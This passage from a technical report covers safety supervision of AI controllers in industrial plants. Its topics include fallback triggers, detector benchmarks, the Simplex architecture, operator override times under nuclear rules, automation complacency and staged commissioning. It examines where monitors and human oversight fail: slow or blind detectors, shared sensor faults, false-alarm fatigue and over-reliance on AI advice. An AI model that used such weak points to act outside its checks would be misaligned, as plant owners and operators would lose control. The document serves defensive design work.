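| Disagreement with a physics model | Readings or effects that contradict known physics | Errors that the model shares, or that are smaller than its own inaccuracy |
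| Low confidence | Cases where the AI's own uncertainty estimate is high | Confident errors |
| Missed deadline | Late, missing or repeated answers | Wrong answers that arrive on time |

Checking each input separately can miss combinations that are absent from the AI's training data. For example, a temperature of 85°C and a closed cooling valve may each be normal, but the training data may not include them together. ISO/IEC says that simple ranges are unlikely to reveal such gaps, especially when there are many inputs.

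The control system can use a physics model to check whether the plant responds to a command as expected. In the reactor, a half-open valve should hold the temperature steady. If the temperature rises by 1°C a minute instead, the sensor, the valve or the cooling has a problem, but the comparison does not show which. Dirt in the cooling system would also cause a lasting mismatch, which could trigger a fallback even if the AI was working well.

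The AI's confidence is the least reliable of these triggers. According to ISO/IEC, classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, and small changes to the input can cause this. Engineers can estimate uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ, but networks trained on the same incomplete data may all give the same wrong answer.

Deadlines are the easiest limits to check. *Physical AI* describes giving each batch of commands an expiry time, after which the plant ignores the batch unless a new check renews it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring several things together, including sensor data, data flow, and the model's latency and outputs.

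A detector that separates normal from abnormal data well may still be too slow. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a learned controller that landed a simulated spacecraft. The tests introduced nine kinds of fault, each with 334 steps left in the run. The detector that best distinguished faulty steps from normal ones took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm (counting a run with no alarm as 334), while the fastest took 49. The slower detector had a very high alarm threshold, equal to the highest score it had given to a separate set of normal data.

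Lowering the threshold enough to recognise 95% of the faulty steps would have made the same detector flag 38% of the normal ones too. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the corresponding figure was 13% for a newer detector and 22% for the older type in the same test. At one check a minute, 13% would mean 187 false alarms a day, so in practice an owner would have to accept missing more faults.

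The detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* were particularly poor at recognising delayed readings. Even the best one for this fault took 323 steps on average to detect it. Time stamps would reveal the delay almost immediately, so a plant should check them rather than rely on machine learning for this fault.

Detectors also tend to perform better in simulators than in real plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. Each detector was set to give a false alarm on 0.1% of normal readings, which is more than one a day at one reading a minute. In the simulator, the traditional statistical methods caught every example of six of the seven disturbances at moderate severity. Detection rates were different at the real facility, where the neural networks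 did worst. The detectors ranked similarly in both places, so a simulator may help an owner choose a detector, but the owner has to measure its detection rate on the actual plant.

### Setting the threshold in the reactor

The cooled reactor shows what a slow detector costs. The supervisor falls back when the temperature has stayed above a threshold for a full minute, and the reactor heats by 9°C during the three-minute correction. To stay below the 100°C trip, the excursion therefore has to cross the threshold by 91°C. In general,

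highest usable threshold = 100 − 3 × correction time in minutes

A slower detector needs a lower threshold, closer to the normal operating temperature of 80°C. Suppose ordinary variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2°C, and each swing across the threshold lasts about five minutes, long enough to pass the confirmation check. The expected number of false fallbacks then rises steeply as the threshold approaches 80°C.

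| Confirmation time | Total correction time | Highest usable threshold | False fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 91°C | About one in 500 years |
| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 88°C | About three a year |
| 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 85°C | About 650 a year |

Real temperature swings probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the 500-year figure is too optimistic. The table also leaves out brief sensor noise, which could cause more false fallbacks if the confirmation time were shorter.

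Raising the set point has the same effect as slowing the detector. If the owner runs the reactor at 86°C to increase output, the 91°C threshold is only 5°C above the set point. The supervisor would then cause about 650 false fallbacks a year, even with a one-minute confirmation. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents. A crew that sees nearly two false fallbacks a day may also switch the supervisor off.

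For the reactor whose heating rate doubles every 10°C, the supervisor has to check the AI's commands instead of waiting for the temperature to rise, because no temperature threshold is early enough. With the cooling valve closed, the reactor goes from 80°C to 90°C in 2 minutes 24 seconds, and above 90°C even full cooling cannot stop the temperature from rising. A correction that takes three minutes would arrive too late even if the supervisor began it at 80°C.

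### The Simplex design

Most fallback arrangements for learned controllers follow a design called Simplex. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller, a fallback controller that engineers can trust, and a decision module that switches between them. The module switches to the fallback controller if the high-performance controller's actions could become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

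The trusted fallback controller can be much less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safety argument does not require the two to do the same job. The AI might minimise steam use while the fallback merely keeps the level within limits. Engineers then have to verify only the fallback and the switch between the two, not the AI.

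The system has to switch while the fallback can still keep the plant within its limits, which may be well before the plant crosses any of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) divides states inside the limits into recoverable and irrecoverable. If the AI has closed the valve and the reactor has reached 99°C, no controller can stop it from tripping, even though it is still below its trip temperature.

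Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. A neural network balanced the pendulum, with a simple proportional controller as the fallback. Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculated an instability index:

V = xᵀPx

Here x lists the pendulum's two angles and two speeds, and P is a table of constants. The researchers chose P so that the fallback could recover the pendulum from any state with V below 1. If V reached 1, the monitor switched to the fallback. The network got control back only after V fell below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum before the network took over again.

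The monitor also checked that the network's answers were fresh. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest answer took 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the four-millisecond control cycle. At one measurement per cycle, those measurements cover only 40 seconds of operation, but the monitor could switch to the fallback if an answer arrived late.

The monitor checked the pendulum's present state, not the state the next command would produce, so a single bad command could still carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues recognised this weakness but left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They do not report how often the network would have failed without the fallback, so the test shows that the design works on real hardware but not how much risk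 it removes.

*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a system that accepts a learned controller's action only if it meets set conditions for stability and safety. Otherwise, a predictive controller or a simpler stabilising one takes over. Performance is lower whenever the fallback is in charge, a drawback that *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes of shields in general. If the AI uses 10% less energy than the fallback but runs only 41% of the time, the overall saving is about 4%.

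*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that developers report how often the system recovers after an intervention, along with its latency, false alarms and safety margins. It adds that frequent unnecessary stops do not solve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

### Handing over without a jolt

Even a well-tuned PID controller can make a sudden, unwanted move when it takes over from the AI. If its integral term keeps accumulating error while the AI controls the valve, the controller's command may reach 90% open while the valve is at 40%. At the handover, the valve would jump by 50 percentage points.

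Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller follow the real valve position. At each step they reset its integral term to

integral term = actual valve opening − Kp · e − Kd · de/dt

where e is the present error. When the controller takes over, its first command then equals the valve's current position, and it moves on smoothly from there.

A smooth handover can be the wrong choice in an emergency. If the AI has wrongly closed the reactor's cooling valve, a fallback that opens it gradually will delay cooling. The supervisor should open the valve to a known safe position at once, despite the abrupt change. It therefore needs to distinguish a precautionary fallback, such as one after a missed deadline in a steady plant, from one that has to undo a dangerous command.

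Another solution is to blend the two controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter for an F-16 test jet that gives the pilot or AI full control well inside the safe envelope and gradually shifts control to a back-up controller as the jet nears the edge. In a plant, blending would avoid a sudden switch, but engineers would have to show that both the blended commands and each controller on its own are safe.

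### Choosing what to fall back to

A conventional controller is usually the best fallback if it can hold the process steady and its sensors still work. The column at Yokkaichi had no conventional controller that could do this, so the fallback there is manual control, which works only if somebody is ready to take over in time.

Holding the last command suits a short interruption in a steady process. A cooling plant, for example, can usually keep its last settings if its cloud connection drops for one five-minute cycle. Doing the same in the reactor would be disastrous if the last command had closed the valve. Rosenthal's supervisor had a milder version of this problem, since the last accepted target had already drifted. The held value should therefore come from a time when the plant was known to be operating normally, and the supervisor should limit how long it is held.

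Switching off the power, which ISO/IEC gives as an example of a fail-safe action, is safe only if the plant becomes safe without power. In the cooled reactor, a shutdown that stopped the coolant pump but left the reactants inside would have the same effect as the AI's worst command, and the reactor would become unsafe in ten minutes. The shutdown has to stop the feed and keep the cooling running. A nuclear reactor also needs cooling after it shuts down, because its fuel continues to produce heat.

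Stopping and restarting a plant adds risks because temperatures, pressures and flows move through ranges that the plant normally avoids. Alhazmi notes that emergency shutdowns expose equipment to these risks. On a grid, disconnecting one line can overload others, as happened in the 2003 blackout.

Safe parking is an option between normal operation and shutdown, in which the controller moves the plant to a stable state. Alhazmi's language models could choose from ready-made procedures that cut production by 25% or 50%, lowered the pressure or brought the plant to its lowest stable rate. He recommends switching to safe parking or to an operator when the plant stops responding as the simulator predicted. The plant's owner has to work out the safe parking state in advance and check that the plant can reach it from the conditions in which the AI is likely to fail.

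### Repeated switching

A fallback can become a hazard if control keeps passing back and forth. Suppose the reactor's supervisor takes over at 91°C and returns control at 90°C, but the AI still has its fault. The AI closes the valve again, and the temperature crosses 91°C and rises towards 100°C before the delayed cooling takes effect. Each cycle brings the reactor close to a trip and wears the valve. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable unless the designers manage the switching properly.

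A much stricter condition for returning control to the AI helps, as in the pendulum experiment. In the reactor, the supervisor might wait until the temperature had stayed below 82°C for half an hour. This prevents rapid switching, but a faulty AI could still cause an excursion every hour. After a second fallback, the supervisor should not return control to the AI until an engineer has found the cause.

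### Independence and shared failures

A supervisor offers little protection against a fault that affects both it and the AI. Suppose both use the same temperature sensor, which reads 5°C too low. The supervisor, set to act at 91°C, then acts at a true temperature of 96°C, and the reactor reaches 105°C by the time the correction works. A trip with its own sensor would act at 100°C. If the trip also used the faulty sensor, it would not act until the true temperature was 105°C, leaving less than two minutes before the reactor becomes unsafe.

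The supervisor should therefore have its own sensor, logic, hardware and power supply. If the AI's computer loses power, the conventional controller should take over without needing a message from that computer. Separate hardware is not enough if the backup copies the fault, as FirstEnergy's second server did.

Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety functions on a single chip, with software that gave each its own processors and memory. This suits a small robot with little room for equipment. It protects the fallback if the network's software crashes or responds late, but not if the chip or its power supply fails. A plant usually has room to run the fallback on a second computer.

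If a plant installs several AI models and takes a majority vote, the models need to fail independently. If each of three models is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong at once only 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each model's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the figure rises to about 0.12%. If half do, it is about 0.5%, so the two extra models only halve the error rate.

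Similar networks are likely to share causes of failure. They may have learned from the same records, in which a dangerous fault never occurred, or from simulators with the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that a system running several copies or versions of a program is still vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce shared failures.

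ISO/IEC lists further ways to make models differ, including separate development teams, training data and hardware. It also suggests using simulations to look for failures that redundant networks share. But if the networks and the test all rely on the same simulator, the test won't reveal the simulator's errors. For the reactor, a pressure sensor with a simple fixed limit may be a better check on the AI than a second neural network, provided the pressure rises early enough when the cooling fails.

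## Giving operators an override that works in time

An automatic supervisor or fallback controller can handle only the kinds of fault its designers foresaw. An operator may know things no sensor measures, for example that a fitter is working on a valve or that a pump sounds wrong, and may see that the AI has made a mistake while every automatic check still passes. A human override is therefore worth having even in a plant with good automatic fallback. But it has to take effect before the process reaches a limit, and people often need minutes to make a decision that an automatic supervisor makes in seconds.

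### Approval, veto and emergency stop

With separate approval, the AI proposes a command, which takes effect only after an operator accepts it. With a veto, the AI acts on its own while an operator watches and can reverse its actions. An emergency stop takes all control away from the AI, and the operator can use it without knowing what has gone wrong.

| Form of override | If nobody responds | What has to fit into the available time |
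|---|---|---|
| Separate approval | The old settings stay in place | Checking the proposal, then the plant's response |
| Veto | The AI's command stands | Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting, then the plant's response |
| Emergency stop | The AI stays in control | Noticing that something is wrong and operating the control, then the plant's response |

Requiring operator approval protects the plant best when the old settings are safe, but it slows the control loop. If the loop can safely lose ten degrees of phase margin, a two-minute approval delay suits only processes whose oscillations have a period of 72 minutes or more.

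Approval also takes the operator's time. If the AI at Yokkaichi had proposed a change every 15 minutes during its advisory trial, and each check had taken two minutes, checking would have filled about 13% of one operator's shift. At one proposal a minute, checking would occupy two operators full time. And approval doesn't help when delay is dangerous. If the reactor's feed surges and the AI proposes more cooling, the reactor keeps heating while the operator reads the proposal.

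A veto lets the control loop run as fast as the AI, but the operator has to catch mistakes after they have reached the plant. A designer could have the AI announce each command and wait 30 seconds before carrying it out. That protects the plant only if somebody is watching the screen, because the AI will carry out any command that nobody vetoes.

The emergency stop needs the least time because the operator does not have to diagnose the problem first. The plant may lose production if the AI was right, and the stop is useful only if the plant is safe once the AI has stopped.

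### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* describes analyses that split the handling of an alarm into detection, diagnosis, planning and action, and compare the time these steps take with the time available. An operator overriding an AI goes through the same steps, and any of them can use up most of the available time.

In the 2003 blackout, noticing the problem was the slowest step. FirstEnergy's operators took almost an hour and a half to recognise that their alarms had failed. Diagnosis is likely to be harder with an AI in control. If the reactor's temperature rises, the AI may have closed the cooling valve by mistake, the valve may have stuck, or the sensor may be wrong. The AI may also be right for reasons the operator can't see. The chiller controller that ran its cooling towers unusually hard was saving energy overall, but its behaviour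 would have looked like a fault to someone watching only the towers.

Deciding to override the AI is difficult because stopping it may reduce production and the operator may have to justify the decision afterwards. The override takes seconds at a control desk and much longer if someone has to walk to a valve.

### Response times in nuclear rules

Nuclear regulators allow operators plenty of time to respond. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, expects safety systems to work for about 30 minutes without operator action. Faults that develop faster than that need automatic protection. Operators may act sooner if they see a need, but the safety case should not normally depend on their doing so.

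ONR calls the 30 minutes a design principle, and the figure is not based on measurements of how long operators take. It rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when many alarms arrive at once and nobody yet understands the situation. ONR counts from the moment the plant indicates to the operator that the safety system has to act. The association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the initiating event, so a slow alarm leaves the operator less than 30 minutes. International guidance suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions in the plant.

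Suppose a crew would be ready to act 12 minutes after the alarm and would then need five minutes to start a pump. The pump would be running after 17 minutes, but under the 30-minute rule the owner must assume it takes 35. If the pump must be running within 33 minutes, the owner needs an automatic start or a specific justification for relying on the crew.

ONR accepts that shorter times may be reasonable for some simple tasks. Its example is a crane driver, who is already at the controls, faces few faults and always responds by stopping the crane. An emergency stop for an AI could fit this description if the signal is clear and stopping is always safe, but a veto that requires the operator to work out whether the AI is right could not.

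The rule is likely to remain after the current revision. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, which went out for consultation in July 2026, keeps the figure of about 30 minutes but counts it from the fault and allows justified exceptions. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

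American practice relies more on testing the crews. Timing has been used to choose between operators and automatic protection since at least a 1984 standard, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). The NRC (2016) warns in its review guide that the time intervals in an older edition came from tests with analogue controls and may not suit newer control rooms.

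The NRC requires a plant's owner to show that the time available for an operator action exceeds the time required, with a margin for uncertainty, but it sets no fixed period. One acceptable margin is the longest time a crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. Every crew performs the action on a simulator of the plant. The crews' average time must not exceed the owner's estimate of the time required, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available.

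Suppose ten minutes are available, the owner estimates that the action takes six, and the margin is three. Five crews take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9 minutes. Their average of 5.8 minutes passes, but the slowest crew needs 12 minutes with the margin, so the design fails. The NRC says the owner should consider automation if the problem can't be fixed.

### Response times in process plants

The 30-minute figure comes from international guidance on power reactors, where diagnosis can be difficult, and ONR accepts that it may have limited value in simpler nuclear facilities. For a chemical plant such as the cooled reactor, this report assumes the owner plans for ten minutes from the alarm to the operator's action, though a plant's own crews may be faster or slower.

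The amount of protection an owner can claim for the operator's response also varies. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, alarm, operator and valve as one function. If the owner claims that this function reduces the risk by a factor of up to ten, the alarm needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one. If the owner claims a larger reduction, the whole arrangement, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip.

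Companies have differed widely in how much risk reduction they credit to an operator's response to an alarm. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some gave no credit, while others allowed a factor of 100. If an AI's errors set off an alarm once a year at two identical plants, a company that gives no credit would count one demand a year on its safety system, and a company that allows a factor of 100 would count one a century.

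*Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, guidance from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, advises crediting only one alarm per event in most cases, because the same person at the same screen has to respond to both. An AI warning followed by a conventional alarm would therefore usually count only once. An exception is a separate field operator with a separate alarm, such as a truck driver who can shut the truck's own valve when a tank overfills.

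### Ten minutes in the cooled reactor

If the AI wrongly closes the reactor's cooling valve, an alarm at 86°C leaves 4 minutes 40 seconds until the trip and 8 minutes until the reactor becomes unsafe. A crew that takes the full ten minutes would respond when the reactor had reached 116°C, six degrees above the safe limit. The owner therefore cannot rely on the override here and has to rely on the automatic trip and the supervisor.

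To avoid a trip, the operator has to notice, diagnose, decide and act within 2 minutes 55 seconds, because the sensor, the valve and the cooling use up 1 minute 45 seconds of the 4 minutes 40 seconds available. Someone already watching the screen might manage an emergency stop in that time and prevent a shutdown, but the owner should give this response no credit in the safety calculation.

An earlier alarm would not solve the problem. An alarm set at 82°C would give operators six minutes before the trip, which is still too little time, and normal temperature swings would set it off constantly.

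Limiting the AI's commands helps more. If the supervisor forbids small valve openings, the AI can't heat the reactor as fast, so the operator has more time to intervene. The table uses the same alarm at 86°C and subtracts the same equipment delays.

| Smallest opening the AI may command | Fastest heating | Time for the operator before a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3°C a minute | 2 min 55 s |
| One-fifth open | 1.8°C a minute | About 6 min |
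| One-third open | 1°C a minute | 12 min 15 s |

Keeping the valve at least one-third open leaves enough time for the ten-minute allowance, and the AI can still warm a cold reactor, which it could not do with a minimum of one-half. This limit adds time only when the AI gives a bad command. If the coolant pump fails or the valve sticks shut, the reactor heats at 3°C a minute regardless of the limit.

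### Operators who only watch

These allowances assume that the operator is alert and knows how to take over, and both become less likely the better the AI works. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, often the hardest, to people. Because the machine does the routine work, operators lose practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge also pointed out that even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

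In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well. Distraction by other work seems to matter as much as boredom, and a control-room crew always has other work. But the task was much simpler than running a plant.

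The NRC raises the same concern about highly automated plants, where too little work can lead to inattention and delayed or missed tasks. Bye asks whether operators can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation of operators who have never done anything else will be able to.

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows the danger of a sudden handover from automation to people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew did not respond in the way needed to recover the aircraft. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on human reliance on AI in nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) cautions against blaming over-reliance alone, but uses the accident to show how fragile skills can become when automation normally does the work.

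The column at Yokkaichi may face a slower version of this problem. Its operators used to adjust the valves by hand, which gave them about 35,000 rounds of practice a year across all shifts. The AI now adjusts them, but manual control is still the fallback. An operator who joined after the change may never have held the level by hand in bad weather.

### Over-reliance on advice

Even an alert operator can follow a bad recommendation from an advisory AI. Stein describes two kinds of error. People may overlook a problem because the automation did not flag it, or they may follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it.

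The best measurements of how automated advice affects people's judgement come from medicine. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states, Stein reports, accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI explained its answers, the drop was 9.1 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In another experiment, researchers deliberately made software for reading heart traces inaccurate, and trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

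Taken at face value, the figures from the 13-state study mean that advice helps on average if it is wrong in fewer than about a fifth of cases. Most suppliers could meet that threshold. But the average is a poor guide for a plant, because an AI is most likely to be wrong in conditions missing from its training data, and those include many of the dangerous ones. An assistant could therefore improve routine decisions but mislead the crew in an emergency.

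Similarly, in cockpit simulations that Stein cites, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not. Experts are generally less prone to such errors than novices, but they still make them. Adding a second person may not help much. In one line of experiments, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag, so an owner who adds a second approver should not assume that the two check independently.

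Some measures reduce over-reliance on automation. Training works better when people experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them about failures. People who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds, but simply having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection.

The studies establish that trained professionals over-rely on automated advice, but none of the participants were running a plant, so the results can't be used to predict how often a control-room crew would do the same. A plant owner can measure this by adding wrong advice to the simulator tests that the NRC describes and counting how many crews follow it.

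Bye suggests giving operators good and bad advice at random during their work to keep them active, though he calls this a wild idea. It fits the evidence on training, but the crew of a live plant would sometimes follow the bad advice, so a simulator is a safer place for it.

### Alarm floods

An operator must pick an alarm out from the others before responding to it. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The industry benchmarks in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* are no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

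Many plants have not come close to this. HPOG, an oil and gas group that works on human performance, compares the recommended rates with actual ones.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms standing at any time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |

If an operator needs 30 seconds to read and judge each alarm, ten alarms take five minutes, and the power industry's peak of 350 would take almost three hours. Human Factors 101 also reports a 12-hour shift at an Esso plant with 8,500 alarms, or about 12 a minute. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*.

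AI can make this worse by adding its own alarms. HSE says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A message that the AI's confidence is low doesn't meet this standard unless a procedure defines the response, such as switching the cooling to the conventional controller, which an operator can do in seconds.

Frequent false alarms also lead operators to wait before acting. With the temperature variation assumed earlier, normal swings would set off the reactor's 86°C alarm about 140 times a year. If the AI wrongly closed the valve once a year, hardly any of the alarms would be real, and a sensible crew would learn to let them clear by themselves. A normal swing lasts about five minutes, but after a wrong closure the reactor trips after 4 minutes 40 seconds, so a crew that waited for the alarm to clear would not act in time to prevent the trip.

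A better alarm would sound only if the temperature is high and the cooling valve is nearly closed. In normal running, a good controller opens the valve as the reactor warms, so this combination should be rare. An operator who hears the alarm would also already know most of the diagnosis.

### Whether a person should approve every action

CISA and its partners advise keeping a human in the loop partly because of latency, but people are slower than many control loops. If the AI takes two seconds and human approval takes another two minutes, the command arrives after 122 seconds instead of two.

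Electricity grids need control at a range of speeds. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) calls human oversight crucial and describes control-room operators who make decisions minute by minute, while data from substations arrive every few seconds. A person can approve a plan to start a generator half an hour from now, but the adjustments a battery's inverter makes to hold the grid's frequency are too fast for anyone to approve each one.

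One answer is for people to set the AI's limits and choose its operating mode, and to leave individual commands to automatic checks. In the reactor, an operator would decide whether the AI may control the cooling today, which set points it may use and how far it may close the valve. The supervisor would then enforce those decisions on every command. The operator has hours to make these decisions, which is enough time for a real check. Du and Chan advise keeping language models out of the fast inner loop for similar timing reasons.

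CISA and its partners come close to this position elsewhere in the same document. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest that a person can step in at safety thresholds, in response to readings from alternative sensors, or when the plant changes state. On this reading, a human in the loop need not approve every valve movement. But they don't specify how much time a person needs to step in, so an owner could satisfy the document's wording with an approval button that nobody has time to use properly.

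There are two good objections to having people set only limits. Limits chosen in advance cover only the situations somebody foresaw, a weakness that automatic supervisors share. And an operator who sets limits once a shift gets even less practice than one who approves commands. CISA and its partners list maintaining operators' training as one benefit of keeping them involved.

The first objection is a reason to keep an emergency stop as well, and the second is a reason to schedule practice. Neither measure makes a person quick enough to keep up with a fast loop. Where the process allows ten minutes or more and changes are few, separate approval is feasible and probably worth the delay. With less time, an owner who relies on approval will have people accepting commands they haven't checked.

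### Designing the override

Bye argues that a design that depends on human oversight has to include the human role from the start. He also asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. The operator's display should therefore show whether the AI, the conventional controller or a person is commanding each valve, and which limits apply. The handover error at Arkansas Nuclear One, where control of the rods was only partly in manual, shows why this has to be visible for each control, not just for the plant as a whole.

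If the medical results carry over to plants, having the AI explain itself helps less. Bye distinguishes between explaining how an automated system works internally and explaining what it is doing and why. For the reactor, a line reading "closing valve because temperature is 76°C" lets the operator check the temperature against a separate thermometer. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs this way, using other sensors or their own senses.

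The stop control has to work even when the AI's computer has frozen. A physical switch that disconnects the AI's outputs from the controllers is better than a button on the AI's own screen, which may depend on the software that has failed. CISA and its partners also advise buyers to specify in the contract when operators can disable AI features built into equipment.

Stopping the AI must also put the plant into a known state, because freezing the last command could leave the reactor's valve closed. The override switch should open the valve or return control to the conventional controller at its old set point, and the display should confirm the change. The AI should stay off until a person turns it back on.

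The stop switch should disconnect the AI but leave the safety system's trips and interlocks working. ONR wants operators to be able to start a safety action but not to cancel a correct one, so neither the AI nor the operator should be able to block a trip to keep production going.

Crews can practice running the plant without the AI and lose little of the energy it saves. If each of five crews did this for two hours a month, the AI would be off for ten hours out of about 730, or 1.4% of the time. A plant that saves 10% of its energy with AI would lose about 0.14 percentage points of that saving. Live practice in calm conditions does not prepare a crew to take over in the middle of a fault, so they also need simulator sessions. The NRC expects owners to keep monitoring whether operators can still perform the actions that the safety analysis relies on, because changes to equipment, procedures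 and training can affect this.

Finally, operators need the authority to stop the AI without being punished if it turns out to have been right. ONR notes the pressure on people who rarely have to take an action and know that it may have a commercial impact. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $50,000 and an accident costs $10 million. If stopping would prevent the accident, it is worth doing whenever

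probability of an accident > 50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.5%

On these figures, even if an operator stops the AI only when they should, 199 out of 200 stops could turn out to be unnecessary. An operator who expects a reprimand after the second unnecessary stop will wait until the danger is obvious, which in the reactor leaves less than three minutes to act.

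## Testing and putting into service by stages

An operator who has never stopped the AI may not manage it in three minutes, and a supervisor that works in theory may fail on real hardware. The owner can test both, together with the AI, before the plant depends on them. Testing should start where a failure does no harm, and the AI should get more control only as it passes each stage. CISA and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then in the working plant. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* sets out a similar plan for the DIII-D tokamak: synthetic data, recorded data, real hardware on a bench, the live network with no control over the machine, and finally a control experiment.

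For the cooled reactor, an owner might set these criteria.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,000 varied runs finish without a trip | A run trips, so engineers revise the AI or its limits |
| Real control hardware, simulated plant | 300 injections of each fault all end within the time budget | Any injection exceeds the budget |
| Silent running beside the live plant | Three months pass with no command outside the limits and no undetected late answer | The plant enters conditions that the simulations left out |
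| Advice to operators | Operators accept 95% of proposals, and engineers can explain every rejection | An accepted proposal causes an alarm |
| Active control, narrow limits | Three months pass with no trip and at most one fallback | The AI causes a trip, or a second fallback occurs |
| Wider limits | Each new limit passes the same three-month test | The AI fails the test, so the old limits return |

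The numbers are only examples, but the owner should set the actual targets before each stage begins, because a team that has just missed a target will be tempted to change it. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, set such criteria in advance for a learned controller for hotel cooling valves. They say this helped them recognise simulator faults that they might otherwise have tuned the controller to work around.

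### Simulation

A simulator lets engineers try thousands of conditions, including several faults at once and states too dangerous to create in the plant, but the results depend on which conditions they choose. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) criticises the usual practice of reporting how closely a learned reactor controller follows a single trajectory instead of how often it succeeds across many scenarios. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a test of a learned nuclear controller on new 48-hour sequences of changing power demand. These came from the same statistical distribution as the training data, so, as the paper acknowledges, the test gives little evidence of how the controller would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

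Engineers should also add noise and delay to their simulations. In an ideal half-second simulation, the tokamak controller in *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) held the plasma's vertical position to within a millimetre. With realistic measurement noise and a two-millisecond delay, the plasma stayed within safe limits but its position began to oscillate.

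Some simulators are too slow to test timing. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) notes that shorter time steps can make a simulation much slower, which limits how often the controller can act. If a controller acts every five minutes in the simulator but every minute in the plant, the simulation has not tested it as it will run. Simulation also cannot reveal problems that the simulator leaves out, such as a sticking valve.

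### A test campaign on two simulated plants

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for deciding whether a trained controller is fit to use. They tested it on simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. The paper machine tests varied sensor noise, delay and drift, and the chemical plant tests combined 21 standard disturbances with noise and sticking valves.

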